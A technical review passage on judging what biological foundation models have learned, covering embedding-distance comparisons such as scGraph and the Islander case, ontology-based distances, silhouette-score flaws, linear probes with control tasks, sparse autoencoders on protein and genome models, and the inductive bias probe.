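|---|---|
| The reference is wrong or incomplete | A second, independent reference sides with the model more often than chance would produce |
| The model uses a valid alternative | A fixed conversion, fitted on some cases, recovers the known quantity on others, and the model's predictions stay accurate on harder cases |
| The model is wrong | The mismatch remains with other references, and new measurements of the disputed cases contradict the model |

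If existing references can't settle the disputed cases, testing some of them is a good use of a small experimental budget. A laboratory that can test 20 pairs of proteins will learn more about the mismatch from pairs on which the model and the database disagree than from pairs on which they agree. It should choose those pairs at random from all the disagreements rather than pick the ones that look most promising for the model.

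## Comparing distances between embeddings with known relationships

Once a team has chosen a reference, such as a family tree of cell types, it has to measure how well the model's representation agrees with it. The team can do this by comparing distances, since two cell types can be near or far apart both in the embedding and on the tree. It can't compare the embedding and the tree directly, because the embedding might be a list of 16 numbers with no fixed meaning, while the tree might have no numbers.

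### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the two sets of distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe using it to test computational models against measured brain activity. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens it to comparing the layouts of two cities that differ greatly in size.

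For *n* items, the researcher computes the distance between the embeddings in each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, finds the reference distance for the same pairs, and correlates the two lists. If the items are groups, such as cell types, the researcher first averages the embeddings in each group. The correlation often uses ranks, because the two scales differ and only the order of the distances is comparable.

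In an invented example with four cell types, A is related to B, and C is related to D. Ranks are in brackets, and tied distances share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 (1.5) | 2 (1) | 10 (5) |
| CD | 1 (1.5) | 3 (2) | 7 (2) |
| BC | 3 (4.5) | 7 (3) | 6 (1) |
| AC | 3 (4.5) | 8 (4) | 8 (3) |
| AD | 3 (4.5) | 9 (5) | 9 (4) |
| BD | 3 (4.5) | 10 (6) | 11 (6) |
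| Rank correlation with the reference | | 0.83 | 0 |

Model 1 puts the two related pairs closest together. Its score of 0.83 is the highest possible here because the reference has ties and the model has none. In Model 2, the related pairs rank 5 and 2. Their average rank of 3.5 equals the average for all six pairs, so the model's distances don't indicate which types are related.

Accuracy can't distinguish the two models. If every cell lies within half a unit of the centre of its type, assigning each cell to the nearest centre classifies every cell correctly in both models. The difference matters to a biologist who asks which type is most like B, because the answer is A in Model 1 and C in Model 2.

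Four types are too few for a real test, since one random relabelling in three would also score 0.83. But in larger tests, most pairs are distantly related. With 100 cell types in families of five, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs are within a family. A correlation over all pairs then mainly reflects the distances between families, so a model could score well while getting the distances within them wrong.

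### Islander

In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) built a real network that behaves like Model 2. They studied cell atlases, which are large datasets that record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The cells come from many batches, so researchers use integration methods to embed them all in one space while trying to remove batch effects.

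Researchers usually judge these embeddings with a set of metrics called scIB. Some measure how well cells with the same label group together, and others measure how well the batches mix. None of the 12 metrics that Wang and colleagues used measures whether related cell types are near one another.

Their network, Islander, has three layers, and its embedding is the 16 numbers in the second. They trained it on the same cells used in the scoring, to predict the same cell-type labels. That would be cheating in an ordinary comparison, but they wanted to find out how high a score is possible without preserving the biology. Across 11 atlases with 3.5 million cells, Islander scored higher overall than all 13 methods they compared it with, including two foundation models. On an atlas of the fetal lung with 144 labelled cell types, it scored about 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the next best method.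 Its lead came from grouping cells by label, and some methods mixed the batches better.

The original embedding of the lung atlas showed fibroblasts, which build connective tissue, as a continuous series of subtypes and kept cells from successive weeks of development in order. Islander split the fibroblasts into separate clusters and obscured the developmental order. The clusters also changed position when the team retrained the network. Across three runs with similar scores, the five nearest neighbours of the airway fibroblasts together included as many as 14 different cell types, some of them immune cells.

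Wang and colleagues then scored the same embeddings with 14 broad labels instead of the 144 detailed ones. Islander's best run scored 0.523. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, scored 0.557, and the deep integration method scVI scored 0.701. Islander's training on the detailed labels had not required it to keep subtypes of the same broad type together.

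Both checks are easy to run. Rescoring with broader labels requires no new training, and comparing neighbours between runs requires no reference. But neighbours that stay the same between runs could still be wrong, since a shortcut or batch effect may produce them every time.

Training on labels doesn't always damage the embedding this much. When the team trained the same network with a triplet loss, which pulls cells of the same type together and pushes different types apart, the embedding was more biologically plausible. Its scIB score on the fetal lung was 0.665, still slightly above the best of the established methods.

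### How scGraph works

Wang and colleagues designed a metric called scGraph, a form of representational similarity analysis, to detect distortions like Islander's. It takes its reference distances from the gene-expression data. Within each batch, the method runs PCA on the 1,000 most variable genes, finds the centre of each cell type after removing the most extreme 5% of cells on each side, and measures the distances between the centres. It then averages these distances over the batches. Because each distance is measured within a single batch, differences between batches don't directly affect it.

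The method measures the same distances in the embedding under test. For each cell type *i*, it correlates the list of distances to all the other types in the embedding, $d_i^{\text{emb}}$, with the list in the reference, $d_i^{\text{ref}}$. The score is the average over the *K* cell types:

$$\text{scGraph} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{corr}_w\left(d_i^{\text{emb}},\, d_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

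The weights *w* are inversely proportional to distance, so close relatives count for more. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Islander had the lowest scGraph score on each of the 11 atlases, with scores ranging from −0.335 to 0.361. The team also retrained the methods on only the fibroblasts, which have nine subtypes.

| Embedding of the fibroblasts | scIB | scGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Islander | 0.786 | −0.036 |
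| scANVI (a version of scVI that uses cell labels) | 0.689 | 0.356 |
| PCA | 0.565 | 0.452 |
| Original embedding from the lung atlas | 0.562 | 0.421 |
| BBKNN (links similar cells across batches) | 0.489 | 0.075 |

Islander's score near zero is good evidence of a distorted embedding. PCA's first place is weaker evidence, because the reference was built with PCA. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and acknowledge that scGraph may also favour the embedding an atlas's creators used when they labelled the cells. BBKNN scored highest on the whole fetal lung atlas, whose creators had used it.

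Wang and colleagues also note that scGraph tends to favour embeddings with more dimensions, needs consistent labels across batches, and does not account for differences between individual cells of the same type. The metric assumes that cells with similar functions should be close together, which may not always be true. They recommend using scGraph alongside scIB, and relying more on scIB when the differences between batches are purely technical.

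The choice of weights can change which model scores higher. In a lung example from Genentech's published *Islander* code, Islander scores 0.847 and the foundation model Geneformer 0.799 when all distances count equally. When close relatives count for more, Islander falls to 0.160 and Geneformer to 0.498, because Islander had kept much of the broad layout but lost the local relationships. Wang and colleagues also chose some of scGraph's settings using the fetal lung atlas, where a version based on log-transformed gene counts did not flag Islander, so the low scores on the other ten atlases are more convincing than the one on the fetal lung.

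### Distances on the Cell Ontology

The Cell Ontology offers a reference that doesn't depend on PCA. The simplest way to measure distance on it is to count the steps from each of two cell types, *i* and *j*, up to their lowest common ancestor, *s*:

$$d(i,j) = \text{steps}(i, s) + \text{steps}(j, s)$$

A parent and child are one step apart, and siblings are two. *PuMA*, which uses a similar count to grade automatic cell labels, gives platelets and corneocytes as an example of siblings. Platelets help blood clot and corneocytes are dead skin cells, but both belong to the category "anucleate cell" because they have no nucleus. *Semantic Similarity in Biomedical Ontologies* warns that counting steps assumes every link at the same level represents the same difference in meaning, which is seldom true in biology.

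A random walk is less dependent on a single path. Imagine a walker who starts at one cell type and moves to a random neighbour at each step, but returns to the start with probability β. If **P** holds the probabilities of moving between neighbours and **I** is the identity matrix, the long-run share of time spent at each type is

$$\mathbf{R} = \beta\left(\mathbf{I} - (1-\beta)\mathbf{P}\right)^{-1}$$

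The distance between two types is 1 minus the corresponding entry of **R**. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced a metric of this kind, scGraph-OntoRWR, in *Biology-driven insights into the power of single-cell foundation models*. The links can also have different weights. *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types* weighted them by the similarity between written descriptions of the cell types, which averaged 0.67 for direct neighbours and 0.49 for types four steps apart.

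Either distance can be a good reference only if the ontology reflects real differences between cells. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* compared step counts with differences in gene expression for 173 cell types from 28 organs. The average expression distance rose from 0.55 at one step to 1.06 at ten, and its correlation with step count was 0.91. But these averages hide the variation between pairs. The standard deviation at one step was 0.37, so some cell types only one step apart had very different expression. In nine other datasets, the correlation across individual pairs was only 0.41, ranging from 0.31 in the kidney to 0.58 in blood. Step count therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in expression distance between pairs (0.41²).

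Some of the disagreements have obvious causes. Two kinds of killer T cell, CD4-positive and CD8-positive, are far apart in the ontology but have similar gene expression. General categories such as "professional antigen presenting cell" are one step from many specific types but resemble none of them closely.

Better agreement with the ontology may therefore mean worse agreement with gene expression. The team retrained its ontology-guided model, scOntoFM, leaving out one training component at a time. Removing the component that aligned distances with the ontology raised the scIB score and greatly lowered the ontology score. Removing the component that separates similar cell types slightly lowered the scIB score and raised the ontology score.

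The study also tested the models on 99 cell types absent from the training data. It estimated where each new type should lie from the positions of known types, giving more weight to those closer in the ontology, and assigned each cell to the nearest estimate. Averaged over the types, scOntoFM was right 28.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, and did better than five other models. This result is more useful than a high ontology score because the task was to identify real cells. The test still favours models whose distances follow the ontology, because it uses the ontology to place the new types.

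### Why silhouette scores mislead

One of the scIB metrics on which Islander did best was the silhouette score. For each cell, let *a* be the mean distance to other cells in its own group and *b* the mean distance to cells in the nearest other group. The silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A value near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. Statisticians designed the score for choosing the number of clusters in a single embedding. Researchers now also use it to compare embeddings, grouping cells by type when they want separation and by batch when they want overlap. For batches, they calculate 1 − |*s*| within each cell type, so that complete overlap scores 1.

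In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) conclude that the score is unreliable for both purposes. They found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone that used it to judge how well batch effects had been removed.

The problem with batches is that *b* measures distance only to the nearest other group. Suppose that four equally large batches contain the same cell type. Batches 1 and 2 overlap, as do 3 and 4, but the two pairs are far apart. A cell in batch 1 has a mean distance of 1 to the cells in each of batches 1 and 2, and 10 to those in each of batches 3 and 4. Then *a* = *b* = 1, so *s* = 0 and the batch score is a perfect 1, despite the large remaining batch effect. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose averaging over all the other batches instead. This makes *b* = (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, and the score falls to 1 − 6/7 =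 0.14. Their full version, BRAS, also replaces ordinary distance with cosine distance.

The same failure occurred in real data. On bone-marrow cells from four batches at two sites, the original batch score favoured embeddings with stronger batch effects. On an atlas of the human breast, it ranked three embeddings in reverse order of quality. It ranked the embeddings of a lung atlas correctly, but their scores differed little.

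When the groups are cell types, the silhouette score is higher for compact, round clusters, although a cluster's shape has no particular biological meaning. In simulations, equally valid embeddings scored 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93. Three very different situations, including one with similar cell types and one with strong batch effects, all scored 0.65. The score still ranked the breast embeddings correctly, probably because the cell types there are well separated and the batch effects are limited.

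Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend combining either a measure of local batch mixing or BRAS with a measure of how well automatic clusters match the cell labels. *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* favours metrics based on each cell's nearest neighbours, which make no assumptions about the shape of a group or long distances. These alternatives solve the silhouette's problems but would not have detected Islander's distortions. On the fetal lung, Islander had near-perfect scores for matching clusters to labels and for keeping cells of the same type connected as neighbours. A metric has to compare distances between different cell types to detect the distortions.

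The right distances also depend on the question. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *scTrilemma* that differences between donors are a nuisance when researchers match cell types across studies, but are of interest when they compare patients. An embedding that removes these differences could be good for matching cell types and useless for comparing patients.

### Features that dominate the distances

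Even with a good reference and a suitable metric, comparing distances can miss much of what a model has learned. Some features affect the distances a lot and others very little, and a feature's effect need not match its importance to the model's answers. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Representation Biases*, a review for neuroscientists.

Their main example is a small network that receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives two answers. The easy answer is the value of one input. The hard answer is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which depends on all four. The researchers trained the network until it gave both answers perfectly on held-out data, then measured how much of the variation in its last internal layer each answer accounted for. The easy answer accounted for more than 50% and the hard one for about 5%, although the task requires both equally.

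A short calculation shows what this does to a comparison of distances. Suppose that a difference in the easy answer adds 10 to the squared distance between two inputs, and a difference in the hard answer adds 1. Both answers are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and nothing else affects the distance. Over a large random set of inputs, the correlations between the squared distances and two possible references are:

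$$r_{\text{easy}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} = 0.995 \qquad r_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} = 0.10$$

A researcher whose reference recorded only the hard answer would get 0.10 and might conclude that the network hadn't learned it, even though the network is always right.

Two causes explain most of the imbalance. One is that networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the representation. Training a network on the hard task first narrowed the gap. The other is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways that produce different internal patterns, which spreads the feature's effect over many directions. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also found that a feature's share depends on how common it is in the data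 and where it comes in the output sequence.

These experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers knew every feature. Lampinen and colleagues cite similar results for convolutional networks, transformers and larger vision models, but they did not test models of cells or proteins, so the size of the problem there is unknown. It is still worth taking seriously because PCA finds the directions with the most variation, which gives scGraph's reference the same bias as the distances it is used to check. If a distinction depends on small changes in a few genes, it may barely affect either set of distances. The two kinds of killer T cell could be an example, since their overall gene expression is similar.

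A good match still has some value despite the objection. The easy feature in the experiment determines one of the network's answers, and comparing distances correctly detects it. A high correlation is evidence that the model's most prominent features agree with the reference, but it provides little evidence about the other features. A low correlation does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

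Lampinen and colleagues consider several remedies and find limits to each. Switching to cosine distance produced similar biases. Giving every direction equal weight would introduce a new bias, because many directions contain only noise. In their small network, all but two directions are irrelevant to the answers. Searching for every possible way of representing the hard answer explained part of the gap, but this requires knowing all the ways in advance, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task.

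A simple model trained to read a specific feature out of the representation depends less on how strongly the feature is represented than a comparison of distances does. A linear readout can in principle amplify a weak signal as much as needed, but noise distorts weak signals more than strong ones, and the usual methods for preventing overfitting penalise the large weights that a weak signal requires.

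Researchers can also change part of the representation and see whether the model's answers change. If they do, that part matters, but researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose which part to change. A strong change to one feature can also mask the contribution of another.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing everything the model can do, then checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. For example, if a cell model reliably distinguishes CD4-positive from CD8-positive killer T cells, but the directions that contribute most to the distances between its embeddings don't separate them, the model must be using information that comparing distances doesn't reveal.

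## Reading known quantities out of a representation

A cell model may distinguish two kinds of killer T cell even if the difference barely affects the distances between its embeddings. A researcher who has the cell labels can look for the distinction directly, usually with a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from another model's representation. The quantity might be a cell's type or whether a genome position lies inside a gene.

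### How to train a probe

The researcher first freezes the model so that its weights can't change. The next step is to run each item through the model and save the numbers that one chosen layer computes. These numbers, paired with the known values, are the probe's training data. If *h* is an item's representation and *y* its known value, a linear probe predicts

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

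$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. To predict a category, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the category with the largest sum. The researcher then tests the probe on whole groups, such as patients or protein families, that are absent from its training data.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a probe of this kind in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter. The probe predicted whether a position in a gene lies in an exon, a part that the cell keeps when it edits the gene's RNA. The team used 94 species and held out whole species, including humans, mice and zebrafish, for testing.

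A quantity may be easier to read from one layer's representation than from another's, so researchers usually train a probe on several layers and keep the best. For the exon probe, Brixi and colleagues chose the layer by the probe's accuracy on a separate set of species. For another probe, which predicts whether a mutation disables the cancer-related gene BRCA1, they chose the layer by the probe's score on the test set. They then compared ten ways of averaging the representation around the mutation and reported the best test score, an AUC of 0.95. Because the test set guided these choices, that figure is probably somewhat too high.

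The result also depends on the size of the probe. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract. A probe with hidden layers can find information in more complicated forms, but it can also do more of the computation itself. If a representation preserves the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from it.

### Comparing with an untrained network

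A probe can also succeed because the quantity is easy to read from almost any representation of the input. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by probing both trained genome models and untrained copies of the same networks. The probes classified stretches of DNA as coming from a bacterium or from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Closely related phages were kept on the same side of the train-test split, as were all bacteria of the same genus. Guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1.

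| Model | Linear probe, trained model | Linear probe, untrained copy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.979 | 0.418 | 96% |
| Evo 2 | 0.974 | 0.704 | 91% |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.951 | 0.583 | 88% |
| megaDNA | 0.910 | 0.260 | 88% |
| Caduceus | 0.835 | 0.723 | 40% |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 24% |

The sequences were 8,000 letters long, or 4,000 for DNABERT-2. The last column uses the calibrated scale, with the untrained copy as the baseline and 1 as the ceiling. Caduceus scored 0.835, but its untrained copy reached most of that score. This is not surprising, because Caduceus had trained only on human DNA. Lindsey and colleagues compare models by subtracting the untrained copy's score from the trained model's, which is misleading for Evo 2. Its difference is 0.27, less than half of megaDNA's 0.65, mainly because its untrained copy scored higher and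 left less room for improvement.

The raw input may also contain a simple cue, such as the share of G and C letters in DNA, which can differ between phages and bacteria. Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the letters of each test sequence, which preserves this share and destroys nearly everything else. Their best classifiers then scored between about 0 and 0.13, so they did not depend much on the cue. A more direct check is to train the same probe on simple properties of the input, such as the frequency of each letter, and compare its score with the original score.

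A high probe score on a balanced test doesn't guarantee success at the task people care about. Lindsey and colleagues also scanned 80 whole bacterial genomes for prophages, which are stretches of phage DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. The best Evo 2 classifier scored 0.680, against 0.794 for geNomad, a conventional tool that also searches for known viral genes. Half the fragments in the first test came from phages, and the team had removed bacterial genomes with obvious phage sequences. Real genomes are mostly bacterial and contain many stretches that resemble prophages but aren't.

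### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained copy shows how much of a score depends on the model's training, but not how much the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this while studying the language model ELMo. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and memorising its label, even if the representation contained nothing else about grammar.

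In their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They then define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In an invented example, a large probe scores 95% on the real task and 85% on the control task, so its selectivity is 10 points. A linear probe scores 92% and 40%, a selectivity of 52 points. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 95% is weak evidence about the representation. The linear probe's 92% is much better evidence, because that probe learns arbitrary labels poorly.

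Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably increase selectivity. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

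This result also points to a weakness of the method, since control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity ranked it as the worst probe in the study, but the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

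*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that must memorise many labels makes the message long, even if it ends up accurate. Researchers also don't have to tune the probe's size to get a useful result. Selectivity remains in use, but a low value should not count as proof that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that a low value only leaves open what the probe has exploited.

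A control task has to match whatever the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would restore the right answer when transplanted. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, much as a biologist might shuffle drug labels within a batch. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one language model and 0.26 for the other.

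Holding out whole protein families prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising a label for each family. The probe could still memorise a label for each of the 20 amino acids, which occur in every family, so a suitable control task would give each amino acid a random label.

### Removing the information

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. For example, a probe that reads planets' positions from a model of their orbits doesn't show whether the model uses gravity to predict them. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, makes the same point about attention weights, which determine how much one position in a sequence draws on another. In one protein model, up to 63% of high-confidence attention weights connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. This overlap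 doesn't prove that the model relies on the structure for its predictions.

To test whether a model uses a quantity, researchers change the representation partway through the network and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If a linear probe reads the quantity along the direction *w*, they can remove it with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After this step, *w* · *h′* = 0, so the probe's output is the same for every item. A new probe may still recover the quantity from another direction. Researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered representations and repeat the removal until no new probe beats guessing. As a control, they also remove the same number of random directions, because any damage to the representation could make the model less accurate.

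Suppose that a model is 90% accurate at its own task before any change.

| Accuracy after removing the quantity | Accuracy after removing random directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | The model uses the quantity or something closely correlated with it |
| 89% | 89% | The model doesn't need the quantity for this task |
| 60% | 61% | Damage of this size harms the model whatever the researcher removes |

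The first result is ambiguous when the two quantities are correlated. If most sick patients in a dataset were scanned on the same machine, removing the direction for disease may also remove much of the information about the machine.

### Sparse autoencoders in protein and genome models

A probe can look only for a quantity that the researcher has chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It computes a long list of features *f*, mostly zeros, from each representation *x* and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

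$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

In the version applied to Evo 2, σ keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. This version turns the 4,096 numbers at each DNA letter into 32,768 features, of which 64 are active on average. Training minimises the difference between *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*. Researchers check whether any feature coincides with known biology only after training.

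Simon and Zou expanded each layer of a small version of ESM-2 from 320 numbers to 10,240 features, then compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot. With more than four million feature-annotation pairs per layer, some would match by chance, so they counted a match only if its F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, compared with at most 46 of the original numbers, partly because the autoencoder had 32 times as many candidates. As a share of candidates, the best results were about 25% for the features and 14% for the original numbers. The features also covered more kinds of annotation, 143 compared with 15.

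As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the scrambled model's representations. None of the features matched a biological annotation, but hundreds responded to individual amino acids. Since amino acid features appear even in a scrambled model, they are not evidence of learning, as a feature for a binding site would be.

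Simon and Zou also tested whether changing a feature changes ESM-2's predictions. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three of the features responded to this repeat. When Simon and Zou increased these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability of glycine at a hidden position three places along. Three other features, which respond to glycine in general, affected only the altered position. This comparison is good evidence that the model uses the first three features to continue the pattern. But Simon and Zou chose the pattern because its effect is easy to measure, and they did not show the same for more complex features such as binding sites.

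To match Evo 2's features to biology, Brixi and colleagues measured how active each feature was inside and outside annotated prophages in 100 bacterial genomes, and chose the one with the largest difference. They then compared its activity in prophages with its activity in other stretches of the same length from the same genomes. This comparison tests whether the feature distinguishes prophages from other DNA. It can't show whether this ability depends on training, because that requires comparison with an untrained copy of the model, as in *LAMBDA*.

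The same feature responded to CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of foreign DNA, often from phages, that bacteria store between repeated sequences. It still responded after the researchers scrambled the spacers, which they take as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. However, a scrambled spacer no longer contains the phage's sequence, so the feature may be responding to the surrounding arrangement.

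Lindsey and colleagues tried the feature as a prophage detector on their 80 genomes. It worked cleanly in some, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for the classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's representations. They suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some bacteria, or that the information may be spread across several features.

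*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 on 55 kinds of annotation, mostly of the human genome. The autoencoder's features were more interpretable than the raw representation for 42 of them, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7. So the autoencoder made the information easier to find, but the comparison does not measure what Evo 2 gained from training.

### Interpretable features from random networks

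Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed why the untrained comparison matters. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, made versions with random numbers in place of the trained weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on both. A separate language model described each feature using examples of text that activated it, then tried to recognise other examples from the description.

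In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The descriptions performed near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random input every time it appeared. But features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words or word fragments, whichever layer they came from. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words.

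Simon and Zou's scrambled protein model produced the same kind of simple feature, one for each amino acid, but it failed their test for biological annotations. This suggests that teams can make such tests more demanding by choosing annotations that depend on context, such as whether an amino acid belongs to a binding site. A feature that only identifies the amino acid will match these annotations poorly.

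*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs 0.90), probing (0.69 vs 0.72) and changing the model's behaviour by editing features (0.73 vs 0.72). A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

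In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that describing a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. He describes translating internal activity into text as tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In one such study, Anthropic trained its model Claude to turn its own internal activity into readable text.

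Biologists can often ask a narrower question without a complete account of the model. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, tested whether two models of gene expression, Geneformer and scGPT, had learned which genes a transcription factor controls. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off. The study extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. For each feature, it took the 20 genes at which the feature was most active and checked whether a database linked more of them than expected for random genes. By this test, 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched known biology. Genes that are active together often share annotations, so a feature could pass by capturing co-expression alone.

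Kendiukhov then set 50 of Geneformer's features to zero, one at a time. The median effect on the model's output was 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the feature's annotation as for other genes. Some of this difference follows from the design, because setting a feature to zero directly changes only the genes where it was active, and the annotation came from the genes where it was most active. The ratio for scGPT was 0.98, which is almost no difference, but that test used the same placeholder expression value for every gene.

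The test of regulation used experiments that had reduced the activity of 48 transcription factors. The features that changed in Geneformer matched the known targets of only three of these factors. Training the autoencoder on more kinds of tissue raised the number to five. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. However, the test could easily miss regulatory knowledge that the model does have, because fewer than three features responded to each perturbation on average and the database of known targets is incomplete.

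## Teaching the model a small new task that depends on the theory

To test whether a model will use a theory when it learns something new, teach it a small new task whose answers depend on the theory, then check its answers on cases it was not taught. This test is more direct than finding a quantity in the model's representation, which doesn't show that the model will use that quantity in new learning. Someone who understands gravity can work out the force on a planet throughout its orbit from a few examples, while someone who has only memorised the shapes of orbits will have to guess.

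*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. The test retrains the whole model many times, each time on a small dataset, and examines how the retrained copies generalise to inputs outside that dataset. Despite its name, it does not read information from a frozen representation.

### How the test works

The researcher first writes the theory as a set of states. In a board game, the state is the arrangement of pieces. For a planet, it is the masses, relative position and relative velocity. According to the theory, the answer to any question about an input depends only on its state.

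The researcher then invents a small dataset that obeys this rule, for instance by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model by continuing its training on this dataset, then record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with perhaps 100 datasets, starting from the original model each time. Because the labels are random, a single prediction may have no right answer, but a model that relies on the state should show a pattern across the datasets.

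Write *m_D*(*x*) for the prediction on input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, and φ(*x*) for the state of *x*. The first measure, R-IB, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The second, D-IB, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

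In an invented example, inputs *a* and *b* are in state 1, and *c* and *d* are in state 2. The two states can be labelled in four ways. The table gives the predictions of three models for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in that order. The second model's predictions depend on a cue that has one value for *a* and *c* and another for *b* and *d*, and not on the state.

| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Follows the state | Follows the other cue | Gives every input the same answer |
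|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| R-IB | 8/8 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1 |
| D-IB | 8/16 = 0.5 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0/16 = 0 |

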